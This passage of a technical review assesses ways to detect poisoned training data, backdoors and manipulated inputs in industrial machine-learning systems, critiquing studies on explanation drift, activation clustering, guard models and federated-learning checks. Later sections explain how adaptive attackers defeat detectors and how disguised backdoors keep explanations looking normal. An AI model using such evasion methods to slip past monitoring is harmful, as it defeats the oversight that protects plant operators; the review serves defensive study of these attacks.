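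The choice of distance also matters. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* documents a commercial monitor that compares how features rank by attribution in live data and in the training data. The monitor divides each feature's training-data attribution by log₂(rank + 1), where rank is the feature's position in the live data, and adds up the results. It then divides this sum by the sum that the training-data ranking would give, and raises an alert if the result is below 0.90.

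In the bracket example, the blue mark rises from fourth place to second, so the score is

(1.50 + 0.05/1.58 + 0.50/2 + 0.30/2.32) / (1.50 + 0.50/1.58 + 0.30/2 + 0.05/2.32) = 0.96

and there is no alert. The formula gives little weight to features that used to be unimportant, and a backdoor cue is usually one of those. The monitor was designed to detect changes in data, not attacks, and AWS closed it to new customers in July 2026.

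### The Telegram experiment

Shakhovska and colleagues tested explanation drift against poisoning on text, not industrial data. They collected 30,066 messages from eleven Telegram channels that report on war, and trained a linear classifier to separate the most forwarded third from the least forwarded third. Its features were 6,000 short sequences of letters. As described earlier, they then planted a rare word in a share of the widely forwarded training messages. These are the results at all five levels:

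| Messages with the cue | Accuracy | Conformal coverage | Explanation drift | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.098 | 0.28 |
| 15% | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.105 | 0.66 |
| 35% | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.120 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.150 | 0.84 |
| 80% | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.177 | 0.88 |

Conformal prediction gives a list of plausible labels instead of a single one, and conformal coverage is the share of new examples whose list includes the correct label. To build the lists, the software uses calibration examples with known labels to find a cutoff such that the model gave the correct label at least that probability in 90% of them. For a new example, it lists every label that reaches the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.3, a bracket with probabilities of 0.6 for "good" and 0.4 for "cracked" gets both labels, and one with 0.95 and 0.05 gets only "good".

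Coverage stayed near 0.90 throughout, as expected, because the calibration and test messages came from the same attacked mixture and the cutoff adapts to whatever the model has learned. In a second version, the researchers calibrated on clean messages only. Coverage measured at that stage was still 0.89 to 0.90, while attack success rose from 0.24 to 0.89.

In the paper's table, accuracy tracks attack success about as closely as explanation drift does, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.79 over the same five rows. This contradicts the paper's claim that drift is the only measured quantity that tracks the attack. Accuracy rises with attack success, but an engineer who investigates unexplained jumps in either direction would notice a rise as easily as a fall. With only five rows, drift's correlation of 0.79 also falls short of the usual 5% significance threshold.

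Drift also responded slowly to the attack. With the cue in 15% of the messages, attack success had already more than doubled, but drift had risen by only 0.007. Even the strongest attack produced about as much drift as a modest shortage of data. Without any attack, drift was 0.18 with 2,400 training messages and 0.13 with 4,000.

The list of changes was more informative than the single distance. As the attack grew stronger, fragments of the planted word eventually made up half of the twenty features whose attributions had increased most. In the bracket example, the blue mark's attribution rises twelvefold, while no other feature in the poisoned model changes by more than 4%. Engineers could read such a list after every retraining, whether or not the distance crosses the threshold.

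### Whether the cue has to be in the photographs

In the Telegram experiment, the messages used for comparison didn't have to contain the cue, because the profile came from the model's weights and each sequence of letters has its own weight. The researchers had fixed the vocabulary so that it could represent the cue.

Their check on a small language model missed the backdoor because they averaged attributions over clean messages, and a cue phrase that isn't in a message can't receive attribution. With the cue in 20% of one class, attack success reached 99%, up from 39% without poisoning. The model's drift was at or above the 0.20 limit even without an attack, so an alarm set there would have gone off constantly. They also ran each level of poisoning only once. A neural network that inspects photographs is more like this model than the linear one.

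Even an unknown cue must appear somewhere in the poisoned training data, so tracing predictions back to that data can reveal it. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a classifier trained to tell sheep from cows learned to recognise sheep by an added patch, and then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A heatmap of such a mistake can't highlight the patch, because the patch isn't in the picture. Tracing the predictions back to pixels in the training pictures made the patch stand out.

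### Grouping training examples by their attributions

Engineers can also compute attributions for the training data itself and look for a group of examples that the model treats differently. In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) tried this on a neural network that detects cyberattacks in network traffic records. To plant a backdoor, they set one field, the maximum time-to-live of the packets, to 66 in 1% of 1.9 million records and labelled the malicious records among these as harmless.

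The model was still 99.3% accurate on clean data, but it recognised only 5% of malicious records with the cue present, compared with 91% without it. The researchers took the records that the model had classed as harmless, computed how much each feature contributed to each decision, and used a clustering program to sort similar records into groups, which produced two. The smaller group contained only records with the cue, 3,233 of the 3,236 in total. The time-to-live field most distinguished it from the larger group.

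When the cue was spread over two fields, the smaller group contained 88% of the marked records. The method needs no clean reference data, but it needs examples that contain the cue, so it wouldn't help a company that buys a finished model without the training data. Høyheim and colleagues add that the method can't distinguish a backdoor from an innocent shortcut, so a domain expert has to decide which it is.

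The backdoor in this test was also easier to find than a real one might be. Time-to-live values in the original data ran from 62 to 64, so anyone who listed the values in each field would have found the 66 without using attributions. The researchers also planted the backdoor themselves and used only one dataset. For the bracket line, the equivalent would be to take all the photographs that the model passes, group them by their attributions, and have an engineer look at a few from each group. The engineer would easily notice a group of photographs with blue dots.

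### Grouping by activations

Another option besides attributions is to examine a neural network's activations, the intermediate values it computes between input and output. The network can classify both a cracked bracket with a dot and a sound bracket as "good", but it may reach that answer through different activations.

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) combines two checks of this kind for medical images. The first divides the training examples of each class into two groups by their activations. This always produces two groups, even if the class is clean, so the method treats the smaller group as suspicious only if it holds at most 35% of the examples. The second finds the direction in which the activations vary most and marks the 10% of each class that lie furthest out along it. Because this check also marks 10% of a clean class, one version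 of the method flags an example only when both checks mark it.

That could still produce false alarms on the bracket line. If 20% of the good brackets have a new coating, they may form the smaller group and also lie furthest out. An engineer would have to look at the photographs to tell the coating from an attack.

According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), activation checks work when poisoned examples form a coherent group and the defender can inspect the model's internals. Poisoned examples may not form such a group in the types of data used in industry. In *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (2025), a backdoor in a classifier of sensor readings worked 98% of the time, and clean and poisoned examples did not form separate groups.

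### Poisoned participants in federated learning

In federated learning, several sites train a shared model without pooling their data. Each site trains a copy on its own records and sends only the updated model to a server, which combines the updates. For example, five plants that make brackets could share a model without sharing their photographs of the parts. The server can't inspect the sites' labels, so it has to check the updates for signs of poisoning instead.

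Singh, Roy and So (2025), in *Zero-Trust Agentic Federated Learning for Secure IIoT Defense Systems*, do this with explanations. IIoT stands for the industrial internet of things, meaning networked sensors and machines. For each update, the server computes a profile of feature importance, φ, on shared validation data and compares it with a reference profile:

stability = 1 − |φ − φ_ref| / |φ_ref|

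The explanation check excludes any participant whose stability is more than two standard deviations below the mean. In simulations with 100 participants and public intrusion-detection data, honest participants had an average stability of 0.89 and malicious ones 0.42. When 30% of participants flipped labels, the shared model was 67.8% accurate with plain averaging and 91.4% with the explanation check. The complete system, which also verifies devices' identities and trains on manipulated inputs, reached 93.2%.

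The exclusion rule can fail when many participants are malicious, which the paper doesn't discuss. If 30% are malicious and the server computes the mean and standard deviation over everyone, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is at least 0.22. The cutoff is then at most 0.32, so a typical malicious participant, at 0.42, is not excluded. The same happens whenever at least a fifth of participants are malicious, whatever the honest and malicious averages are, because the attackers increase the standard deviation used to set the cutoff. To avoid this, the server would have to learn the normal standard deviation before any attack.

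Singh and colleagues report other failures. Poisoning in small steps got past the check and lowered accuracy by 7.3 points after 50 rounds. When 40% of participants colluded, accuracy fell to 78.4%. When each site had data from only one class, the check wrongly flagged 8.2% of honest participants, which could be a problem for plants that make different products. Only software can use the explanations, because the features are 40 mathematical combinations of the original measurements, so a plant operator couldn't tell whether an explanation made sense.

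### What users' ratings could add

Operators can judge whether a reason makes sense, which a distance between profiles can't measure. When a program reports that blue marks now matter twelve times as much, an operator knows that blue paint has nothing to do with the strength of a bracket.

One complaint about an explanation means little, but several about parts that share a feature could be informative. Suppose operators mark ten explanations as nonsense in a shift, and three of these concern brackets with blue marks, which make up 2% of production. If complaints were unrelated to the marks, three or more of the ten would concern marked brackets in fewer than one shift in a thousand. However, if the software searches hundreds of properties for shared features, it will find some matches by chance.

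No published study appears to have tested whether ratings of explanations reveal poisoning. In the nearest test, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to rely on planted cues such as a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Only some participants knew that there might be a misleading cue.

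Participants without that warning gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 with no explanation and 3 with each of three kinds of explanation, so they became less enthusiastic but didn't reject it. The median fell to 2 only in the group that had received the warning and saw explanations based on named concepts. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations are ineffective when the user doesn't know the cue.

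The results may be slightly more encouraging for a factory. Unwarned participants who saw heatmaps rated the normal model 4 and the faulty one 3. A company that averages many ratings could notice such a drop after retraining, even if no operator is sure that anything is wrong. But in a separate automated test, heatmaps also tended to highlight the planted tag in models that ignored it, so operators might complain about blue dots in the heatmaps of a healthy model.

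*When Backdoors Speak* (2024) found that backdoors lower the quality of the written explanations that language models give for their own answers, so users might notice the drop. But *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies from 2026 in which people often found such explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) also demonstrates that an attacker who controls the training can make a backdoored model keep its normal explanations.

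Asking inspectors about the model as a whole may work better than asking them about one bracket at a time. In a user study for *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants see the visual features that an image classifier has learned, each illustrated by ten small image patches, and mark those irrelevant to the task. The study concerns accidental shortcuts, such as snow in pictures of wolves, but an experienced inspector on the bracket line could do the same after each retraining, before the new model goes into use. If the model had learned a feature for the blue dot, the inspector would see ten patches of blue paint without waiting for a dotted bracket to arrive.

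## Detecting manipulated inputs while the model is running

An evasion attack doesn't change the model, so comparing explanations before and after retraining won't reveal it. If malware on the camera computer starts altering photographs, the company has to notice something odd in the photographs, in the model's response to them, or in what the operators do next.

### Putting a guard in front of the model

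*Machine Beats Machine* (Rožanec, Papamartzivanos and colleagues, 2022) proposes a two-layer design in which one model checks whether someone has tampered with the input and another does the task. On the bracket line, a guard model would check each photograph before the inspection model does, and suspicious photographs could go to an operator together with the bracket. Engineers could replace the guard model without retraining the inspection model.

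The researchers tested guard models on 1,194 pictures of a decorative part of a Philips shaver. Some were originals, and the rest had been altered with a single attack method, projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD computes how each pixel affects the model's output, changes each pixel's value slightly in the direction that makes the output more wrong, and repeats this several times, keeping each pixel's total change within a fixed limit.

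Many tiny changes can add up to a large effect. Suppose a bracket photograph has 100,000 pixels, each with a weight of plus or minus 0.001 in the model's raw score. Changing every pixel by 0.01, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), can lower the raw score by 100,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 1. If a sigmoid function converts the raw score to a reject score, this can lower the reject score from 0.62 to 0.38, so the bracket passes.

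Rožanec and colleagues gave the guard models one of three descriptions of each picture:

- embeddings, which are the numbers that an existing image network (ResNet-18) computes just before its final answer
- a histogram of how many pixels have each shade of grey
- the structural similarity index (SSIM) between the picture and a plain white image

They computed each description for the whole picture and for two crops, which makes nine settings. In every setting they trained two supervised models, logistic regression and CatBoost (a combination of decision trees), on pictures labelled as attacked or clean. They also ran k-means, a clustering method, to sort the pictures into two groups without using labels. Their score was 2 × |0.5 − AUC|, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

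K-means scored a perfect 1.0000 in all nine settings. The supervised models scored between 0.0003 and 0.0228, and even the highest of these corresponds to an AUC of about 0.51 or 0.49.

### Why these scores need checking

It is very odd for k-means to succeed where logistic regression fails. K-means assigns each picture to the nearer of two centres, so the boundary between its groups is a flat plane. Logistic regression also draws a flat boundary, and it uses the labels to place it. If a plane separates attacked pictures from clean ones perfectly, logistic regression should find that plane or one nearly as good. The result is even odder with SSIM, which normally gives one number per picture. A single cutoff would then be enough to separate the pictures, and a decision tree finds such a cutoff in its first step.

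The supervised scores may be reversed, so that 0.0003 means almost perfect separation. Results from a second clustering method, DBSCAN, give some support to this guess. For all three descriptions, DBSCAN's groups matched the labels best on a narrow, full-height crop of the picture. CatBoost and logistic regression had their lowest scores on the same crop, as they would if those scores measured error. A fault in the labels or the scoring code could also be responsible, and only a rerun would show which explanation is right.

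DBSCAN groups pictures that lie close together and labels isolated pictures as noise. With SSIM, it found two groups and misplaced at most one picture. With histograms, it found one group and labeled about half the pictures as noise, which Rožanec and colleagues count as a failure. But their published scores match a split in which the noise contains all 591 pictures of one class and only 12 to 30 of the 603 in the other. If the 591 are the attacked pictures, raising an alarm for every picture labeled as noise would have caught every attack, with a false alarm rate of 2% to 5%.

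SSIM's success has a simple explanation. SSIM compares two pictures patch by patch, and a white patch has no contrast or structure to compare. The formula for each patch then reduces to a brightness term multiplied by

C / (σ² + C)

where σ is the standard deviation of the pixel values in the patch and C is a small constant, usually 0.0009 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a smooth patch with σ = 0.01, this factor is 0.90. If an attacker adds pixel noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, it falls to 0.08. So the best feature in the study largely measures how grainy a picture is.

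If the attacker adds noise of only 0.01, the factor falls to 0.82, and a dim lamp that makes the camera's images grainier might have the same effect. Rožanec and colleagues acknowledge that SSIM may miss weak alterations. They also say the alterations in their test were evident to the human eye, so an operator looking at the screen could have caught them too.

Another problem with clustering on a running line is that k-means would find two groups even on a day without an attack, just as the activation check splits a clean class in two. DBSCAN needed at least ten similar pictures to form a group. Both methods used a large batch of attacked pictures. A detector that checks one bracket at a time would need a fixed cutoff, which engineers would have to set using clean photographs.

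### Ten attacks on production pictures

*Towards Robustifying Image Classifiers against the Perils of Adversarial Attacks* (Anastasiou, Karagiorgou and colleagues, 2022) tests ten attack methods on pictures from the same Philips factory. One set contained 592 pictures of a decorative shaver part, divided about equally between good parts, parts with flow lines and parts with marks. The other contained 3,564 pictures of printed logos, of which 2,700 were good and the rest had double or interrupted prints. The paper assumes that the attacker has broken into the inspection camera or one of the servers.

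One study compared two kinds of defence. Four defences clean up a picture before it reaches the classifier, by reducing the number of brightness levels, compressing the file, smoothing neighbouring pixels, or rebuilding a less noisy version. The other kind, adversarial training, adds attacked pictures with their correct labels to the training data. Adversarial training restored accuracy best overall. At least one clean-up method worked against each attack, but none worked against all of them.

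A model with adversarial training can classify an attacked picture correctly, but it doesn't flag the attack, because attacked and clean pictures of good parts have the same label. Anastasiou and colleagues therefore added a "multiclass discriminator", which has a clean and an attacked version of each category, so the three logo categories became six. The discriminator identifies what a picture shows and whether the picture was attacked, but not which attack was used.

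The researchers trained a new discriminator for each attack method, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would detect an attack it wasn't trained on. They report high accuracy on the shaver parts, for example against PGD, but present the accuracies only in charts. They contradict themselves about two families of attack on the logos, describing the effect on accuracy as not notable in one passage and as high and beyond recovery in a later one.

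These attacks were also fairly crude. PGD could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly ten times a common limit in research on inconspicuous attacks. The paper describes the resulting logo pictures as noisy, with altered colours. For the bracket line, the useful part is the discriminator's design, which could let an operator see "cracked, and the photograph looks altered" instead of just getting no verdict.

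### Checking the reasons for a verdict

An attacker can make pixel noise faint, but the noise still has to change the model's output, and it may do so by making the model rely on unusual features. Software can check for this by computing the input's attributions, which estimate how much each feature contributed to the output, and comparing them with those of normal inputs that received the same output.

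Suppose that for ordinary rejected brackets, the dark line contributes 0.50 to the score on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Glare contributes 0.10 and hole position 0.05, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. A new bracket is rejected with attributions of 0.05 for the line, 0.65 for glare and 0 for the hole. Dividing each difference from the average by its standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them up gives

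(−0.45/0.10)² + (0.55/0.05)² + (−0.05/0.05)² = 142

If the three attributions were independent and normally distributed, only 1% of ordinary rejects would score above 11.3, so the software would flag this bracket. A badly aimed lamp could produce the same explanation, so the flag doesn't prove an attack.

The comparison has to use brackets with the same verdict. Most brackets pass, and the dark line contributes little to their scores, so a genuinely cracked bracket would look abnormal every time if it were compared with all brackets.

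Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, developed an early version of this check for small photographs and handwritten digits. They used SHAP to measure how each neuron in the classifier's last hidden layer, rather than each pixel, pushed the output towards or away from each class. For the photographs, the layer's 64 neurons and the ten possible classes gave each picture a "signature" of 640 numbers.

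In one example from Fidel and colleagues, an attack made the classifier mistake a car for a cat. The picture still looked like a car, but its signature combined parts of the usual car and cat patterns. Fidel and colleagues suggest that small alterations can't easily change robust features, such as wheels, and instead exploit fragile patterns that people don't notice. They call this explanation speculative.

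The detector is a neural network trained to separate normal signatures from attacked ones, using more than 10,000 attacked examples for each of the two collections. Its AUC was 0.966 on the photographs and 0.967 on the digits. When tested on an attack left out of training, it had an AUC of 0.965 on the photographs and 0.973 on the digits, so it seemed to generalise well. But an attack was defined as a method combined with a way of measuring the size of the change, so the training data could still contain a close variant of the attack left out.

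Newer work on general photographs gives a similar result. The detector in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) was trained only on PGD examples and still performed well on four other attacks. Makridis, Theodoropoulos and colleagues (2022) used explanation methods to defend a classifier of manufacturing images, which are closer to the bracket line than general photographs are, in *XAI enhancing cyber defence against adversarial attacks in industrial applications*.

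### Industrial sensor data

Perales Gomez, Fernandez Maimo and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to industrial time series in *Detection of Adversarial Attacks Using Deep Learning*. They started with software that detects anomalies in a plant's sensor readings, ran interpretability methods on the readings, and trained a separate deep-learning model on the results to distinguish manipulated samples from ordinary ones. Their data came from the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated chemical plant, and SWaT, the Singapore water treatment plant in Kravchik and colleagues' experiment.

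Perales Gomez and colleagues compared their method with adversarial training, which made the anomaly detector worse at detecting ordinary anomalies. Its F1 score fell from 0.929 to 0.707 on the chemical plant and from 0.972 to 0.923 on the water plant. If precision and detection rate were equal, the detector would miss 29% of anomalies on the chemical plant instead of 7%. They attribute the loss to adversarial training blurring the boundary between normal and anomalous readings. A separate model avoids this because it does not change the anomaly detector.

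The separate model also took 42.5% less time to train on the chemical plant and about 90% less on the water plant. It was slower in use because the software has to compute an explanation for every sample, but it was still fast enough for real time. The F1 scores are a good reason to prefer a separate detector, but they measure how well the plant's software finds anomalies after adversarial training, not how many manipulated samples the detector catches.

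Detections on sensor data are also easy to miscount. *A Methodology for Evaluating the Robustness of Anomaly Detectors to Adversarial Attacks* notes that altering a harmful sample too much can make it truly normal. For example, if someone alters the data of a denial-of-service attack until it no longer overloads anything, a detector is right to let it through. Engineers should therefore check that each test attack would still do damage. They could start with the six attacks in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2024), which tested them and five defences on three neural networks with data from the same simulated chemical plant.

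In *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS*, Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues (2025) tested a more realistic attacker, who couldn't see inside the target model. This attacker trained a substitute model on the same data, attacked it, and then used the altered readings against the target. The tests used two datasets, one describing sessions at electric vehicle charging stations and the other from a test set-up imitating the clean rooms of semiconductor factories. The attacks changed only continuous measurements, such as temperature, and kept them within valid ranges.

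The attacks transferred well. On the charging data, the CatBoost anomaly detector's detection rate fell from 92% to about 69% under one of the stronger attacks at a moderate setting, and to 51% at the highest setting. On the clean-room data, the same attack lowered CatBoost's detection rate from 98% to 85% and then to 75%.

Meskini and colleagues then compared ways to detect the altered readings. One group of methods simplifies the input, for example by rounding each measurement to one of 16 levels, and raises an alarm if the model's output changes too much. Rounding is meant to destroy a finely tuned attack but hardly affect an unaltered reading. Its F1 score ranged from 0.09 to 0.79 depending on the model and data, so a company can't assume that rounding will work on its own system.

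Training on attack examples made a much larger difference. A CatBoost detector trained on weakly altered readings had F1 scores of 0.93 to 0.95 on the charging data and 0.99 on the clean-room data, including on attack methods that were not in its training data. An isolation forest, which flags unusual readings and was trained only on unattacked ones, scored between 0.33 and 0.42. A detector that flagged every reading would score 0.33 if a fifth of them were altered.

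All the attacks in this comparison used gradients, meaning they calculated how each measurement affected the substitute model's output. The detectors' performance on unseen attacks is therefore weak evidence of how they would handle a different kind of attack, such as replaying old readings. The researchers also didn't test the detectors under concept drift, which a real plant would experience.

### An explanation check without attack examples

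*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (Sharma, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results without training on attacks. The researchers tested a neural network that classified network traffic from 105 connected devices as harmless or malicious. They computed SHAP values for 39 traffic features and trained an autoencoder to reconstruct these values for clean records. The software flags a new record as manipulated if its reconstruction error is above the 99th percentile of the errors on clean validation data.

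In the test, the detector wrongly flagged 45 of 10,000 clean records, or 0.45%. It missed 52 of 10,000 records altered by a simple one-step attack, none altered by PGD, and 96 altered by DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters a model's classification. A comparison model that used adversarial training raised 265 false alarms and missed between 790 and 3,351 altered records, depending on the attack.

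The attacks drastically changed the attributions. The time between packets normally ranked 33rd of the 39 features in importance, but it rose to second under the one-step attack and fourth under PGD, a shift large enough to detect easily. However, the paper's table gives identical attributions for the one-step attack and DeepFool on every feature, although the detector missed different numbers of records under the two attacks. One column is probably a copy of the other, so the table is poor evidence of how DeepFool changes explanations.

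The choice of clean records is a more serious concern. According to the paper's description, the autoencoder uses only the attributions of malicious traffic. When an attacker successfully disguises a malicious record, the classifier labels it harmless, and in a real network it arrives among many harmless records. The test should therefore check whether the explanation for a disguised record differs from the explanations for harmless ones. If the 10,000 clean test records were all malicious traffic, the false alarm rate of 0.45% doesn't cover the harmless records that make up most of a normal day's traffic.

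The attacks Sharma and colleagues define could also alter any feature, including the flags that identify a protocol. Some of the altered records may therefore be ones no real device could send, which would make them easier to spot. Meskini and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving such features unchanged.

| Detector | Test data | Result | Attack examples for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means (Rožanec and colleagues) | Shaver pictures | Perfect separation | No labels, but the data included many attacked pictures |
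| SHAP signatures (Fidel and colleagues) | Small photographs, digits | AUC of 0.97 | More than 10,000 per collection |
| SHAP and autoencoder (Sharma and colleagues) | Network traffic | 99.0% to 100% detected, 0.45% false alarms | None |
| CatBoost (Meskini and colleagues) | Charging stations, clean room | F1 of 0.93 to 0.99 | Yes, weakly altered readings |
| Isolation forest (Meskini and colleagues) | Charging stations, clean room | F1 of 0.33 to 0.42 | None |

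The results with and without attack examples conflict. Perhaps attributions reveal manipulation better than raw readings do, since Sharma and colleagues used attributions and the isolation forest didn't. Or perhaps their attacks were easier to detect. Testing both detectors on the same realistic attacks would help distinguish between these explanations. Until then, a company with only clean data shouldn't expect a detection rate of 99%.

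### False alarms and computing time

At 1,000 brackets a shift, a false alarm rate of 0.45% would produce four or five false alarms, which one person could check. Fidel and colleagues report high detection rates for most attacks at a false alarm rate of 5%, but that rate would produce 50 false alarms a shift, more than twice the 20 overrides operators normally make.

Explanations take time to compute. Calculating exact SHAP values for three features requires the model's output for eight combinations of known and missing features. For 39 features, the number of combinations is 2³⁹, or about 550 billion, so practical software approximates the values. Fidel and colleagues used a version of SHAP designed for neural networks. They also explained 64 neurons instead of every pixel, which greatly reduced the number of inputs. Sharma and colleagues call their method fast but give no timings.

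In tests by Meskini and colleagues, the best detectors took less than a tenth of a millisecond and used about 3% of the processor, but they worked on only a handful of measurements and computed no explanations. Simplifying the input took more computing power and detected less in the same tests.

Speed matters less for brackets than for network traffic. If a shift lasts eight hours, a new bracket arrives about every 29 seconds, which should leave enough time to explain each verdict. A plant that checks hundreds of sensors every second might have to run a quick check on every reading and compute explanations only for suspicious ones. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025) describes a similar approach for nuclear reactor signals. Because an anomaly can also come from a faulty sensor or an ordinary operational change, the software first detects the anomaly, then uses a version of SHAP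 adapted to time series to judge whether someone injected false data.

Showing explanations can also help an attacker. In the dissertation *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids*, Sánchez Collado (2026) used explanations to guide attacks on several systems, including industrial vision and software that recognises power-quality problems, such as disturbances in the electricity supply. The attack on the power-quality software poisoned its training data, so it doesn't test a detector of manipulated inputs. But it gives the bracket company a reason not to show exact attributions to everyone with a login. A heatmap already shows a dishonest operator where to wipe the oil, and precise numbers would help someone fine-tune an attack.

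### What operators' overrides add

All the automatic checks above depend on the data the model receives. If malware replaces the photograph of a cracked bracket with an old photograph of a good one, both the pixels and the explanation are normal. Comparing hashes could catch an exact copy, but not a copy with one pixel changed. Someone would have to look at the bracket itself to notice the crack.

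Operators can override the software only after it has judged a bracket, and they rarely override it on brackets it has passed. Their overrides are still useful because operators and software make partly different mistakes. Suppose one photograph in 10,000 is manipulated, and the detector flags 99% of manipulated photographs and 0.45% of ordinary ones. In a million photographs, it flags 99 manipulated ones and about 4,500 ordinary ones, so only about 2% of the photographs it flags are manipulated.

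Suppose also that operators handle the brackets and override 2% of verdicts based on ordinary photographs and 40% of those based on manipulated ones. The 40% is the share of evasion attacks that households noticed in the heating study, so it is only a rough guide for a factory. Operators would then override the verdicts on about 40 of the flagged manipulated photographs and 90 of the flagged ordinary ones, so 31% of the cases with both a flag and an override would be real attacks.

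This assumes that detector alarms and operator overrides occur independently for ordinary photographs. A dirty lens can cause both, so the real figure would probably be lower. The company shouldn't ignore alarms without an override, because in this example it would miss 60 of the 100 manipulated photographs. It makes more sense to start with the photographs that have both an alarm and an override, then investigate the rest.

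Overrides can also help improve the detector. Meskini and colleagues' results suggest that labelled attack examples are very valuable, and a factory will have few real ones. When an operator overrides a verdict, an engineer could photograph the same bracket again with a separate camera and run the model on both pictures. If the verdicts differ, something was wrong with the original photograph, and the engineer can check for dirt, poor lighting or tampering. The engineer can then label a photograph with confirmed tampering as an attack example, and one with harmless glare as a clean example of the kind that causes false alarms.

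Most attack examples would still have to come from engineers attacking their own model. The company should also require that second photograph before an override can change the detector's training data. Otherwise, someone with a stolen login could mark manipulated photographs as false alarms and train the detector not to flag them.

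## Testing a detector against an attacker who knows it is there

Most of the detectors described so far were tested on attacks designed only to fool the model. A real attacker may also know which detector the company uses and try to avoid triggering it. Researchers call such an attacker adaptive. A detector's score against fixed attacks is a poor predictor of how well it will detect adaptive ones, even when that score is high.

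In an earlier example, changing every pixel of a bracket photograph by 0.01 lowered the reject score from 0.62 to 0.38, so the bracket passed. Suppose a detector measures grain and flags any photograph with pixel changes above 0.02. Engineers test it on attacks that change each pixel by 0.03, and it catches all of them. An attacker who knows the limit changes each pixel by 0.01, which is still enough for the bracket to pass, and the same detector catches none of these attacks.

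### Ten published detectors

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten detectors from seven papers, using handwritten digits and small colour photographs. They considered three attackers. The first did not know there was a detector. The second knew how the owners had trained it but had neither the finished detector nor their exact data. The third knew everything about it.

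The attacker with full knowledge defeated all ten detectors. Five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on the simpler data. Six were much weaker than believed even when the attacker was unaware of them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the original tests used. For example, one detector caught 99% of simple attacks on photographs. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary pictures.

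Another of the ten detectors, like Anastasiou and colleagues' discriminator for shaver parts, gives the classifier an extra category for attacked pictures. It caught 98.5% of attacked digits when the attacker ignored it, but every attack succeeded once the attacker took it into account, with only about 10% more alteration to the pictures. The extra category is one more output of the same network, so an attacker can lower its score while raising the score of the wrong digit.

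One detector worked only because the digit pictures it was tested on have borders that are almost always pure black, where ordinary attacks leave faint marks. On photographs, which have no such borders, it could not tell attacked pictures from clean ones. Photographs of brackets on a plain background could mislead engineers in the same way.

The detector that was hardest to evade ran the network many times on each picture, with random parts switched off, and flagged the picture if the answers varied. It still caught 60% of the pictures altered in Carlini and Wagner's first attack. They worked out why the attack failed, redesigned it and succeeded 98% of the time. They had to alter photographs about five times as much as they would to fool an undefended network, but people still couldn't see the changes. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported that the detector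 was fairly robust.

Later results follow the same pattern. In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) trained six types of detector on general photographs and pictures of house numbers. All had an AUC of 1.00 against ordinary PGD attacks. Against attacks aimed at the classifier and the detector together, the average AUC was about 0.13 on the photographs and 0.00 on the house numbers. At a 5% false alarm rate, about 85% of these attacks succeeded on the photographs and about 98% on the house numbers.

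An AUC of 0 means every attacked picture got a lower suspicion score than every clean one, which is worse than guessing. Engineers could catch those pictures by also flagging unusually low scores. But an attacker who knew about that rule could stop altering a picture once its score was typical of a clean one.

### When the explanation looks normal

An attacker can manipulate the explanation as well as the verdict, which is another weakness of comparing explanations. *SoK*, a survey of such attacks by Noppel and Wressnegger, sorts them by whether the attacker controls the input, the model or the whole system, including the software that produces the explanations.

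An attacker may need to control only the input to disrupt an explanation. *eXIAA* (2025) describes invisible image changes that alter the explanation but barely affect the prediction. On the bracket line, an attacker could use them to produce nonsensical heatmaps for correctly judged parts, and the resulting complaints could hide a real attack among false alarms. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025) warns of a more direct danger, an input that makes a harmful state look harmless and produces an explanation that supports the mistake. An operator who checks the explanation would then become more confident in the wrong verdict.

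An attacker who controls training can build the deception into the model, as *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* shows with disguised backdoors. In tests on small photographs, adding the trigger changed the model's prediction almost every time but left the explanation heatmap as it was, and accuracy on clean images stayed within about a percentage point of the original 91.9%.

The researchers then tried a defence that cuts out the area a heatmap highlights and pastes it onto clean pictures to see whether the model's verdict changes. This test distinguished pictures with the cue from clean ones with at least 97% accuracy for an ordinary backdoor, but at most 66.4% for the disguised one, where guessing would give 50%. The heatmap no longer pointed to the disguised backdoor's cue, so the defence cut out the wrong area.

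An unchanged heatmap can still reveal an attack. On a cracked bracket with a blue dot, it would highlight the crack next to the verdict "good", and an operator might object. The researchers recognised this problem when they attacked a program that detects malicious Android apps, so they made the explanation list harmless features instead. The ten features shown to the analyst matched the attacker's chosen list 99.9% of the time. The equivalent on the bracket line would be a heatmap that highlights clean metal.

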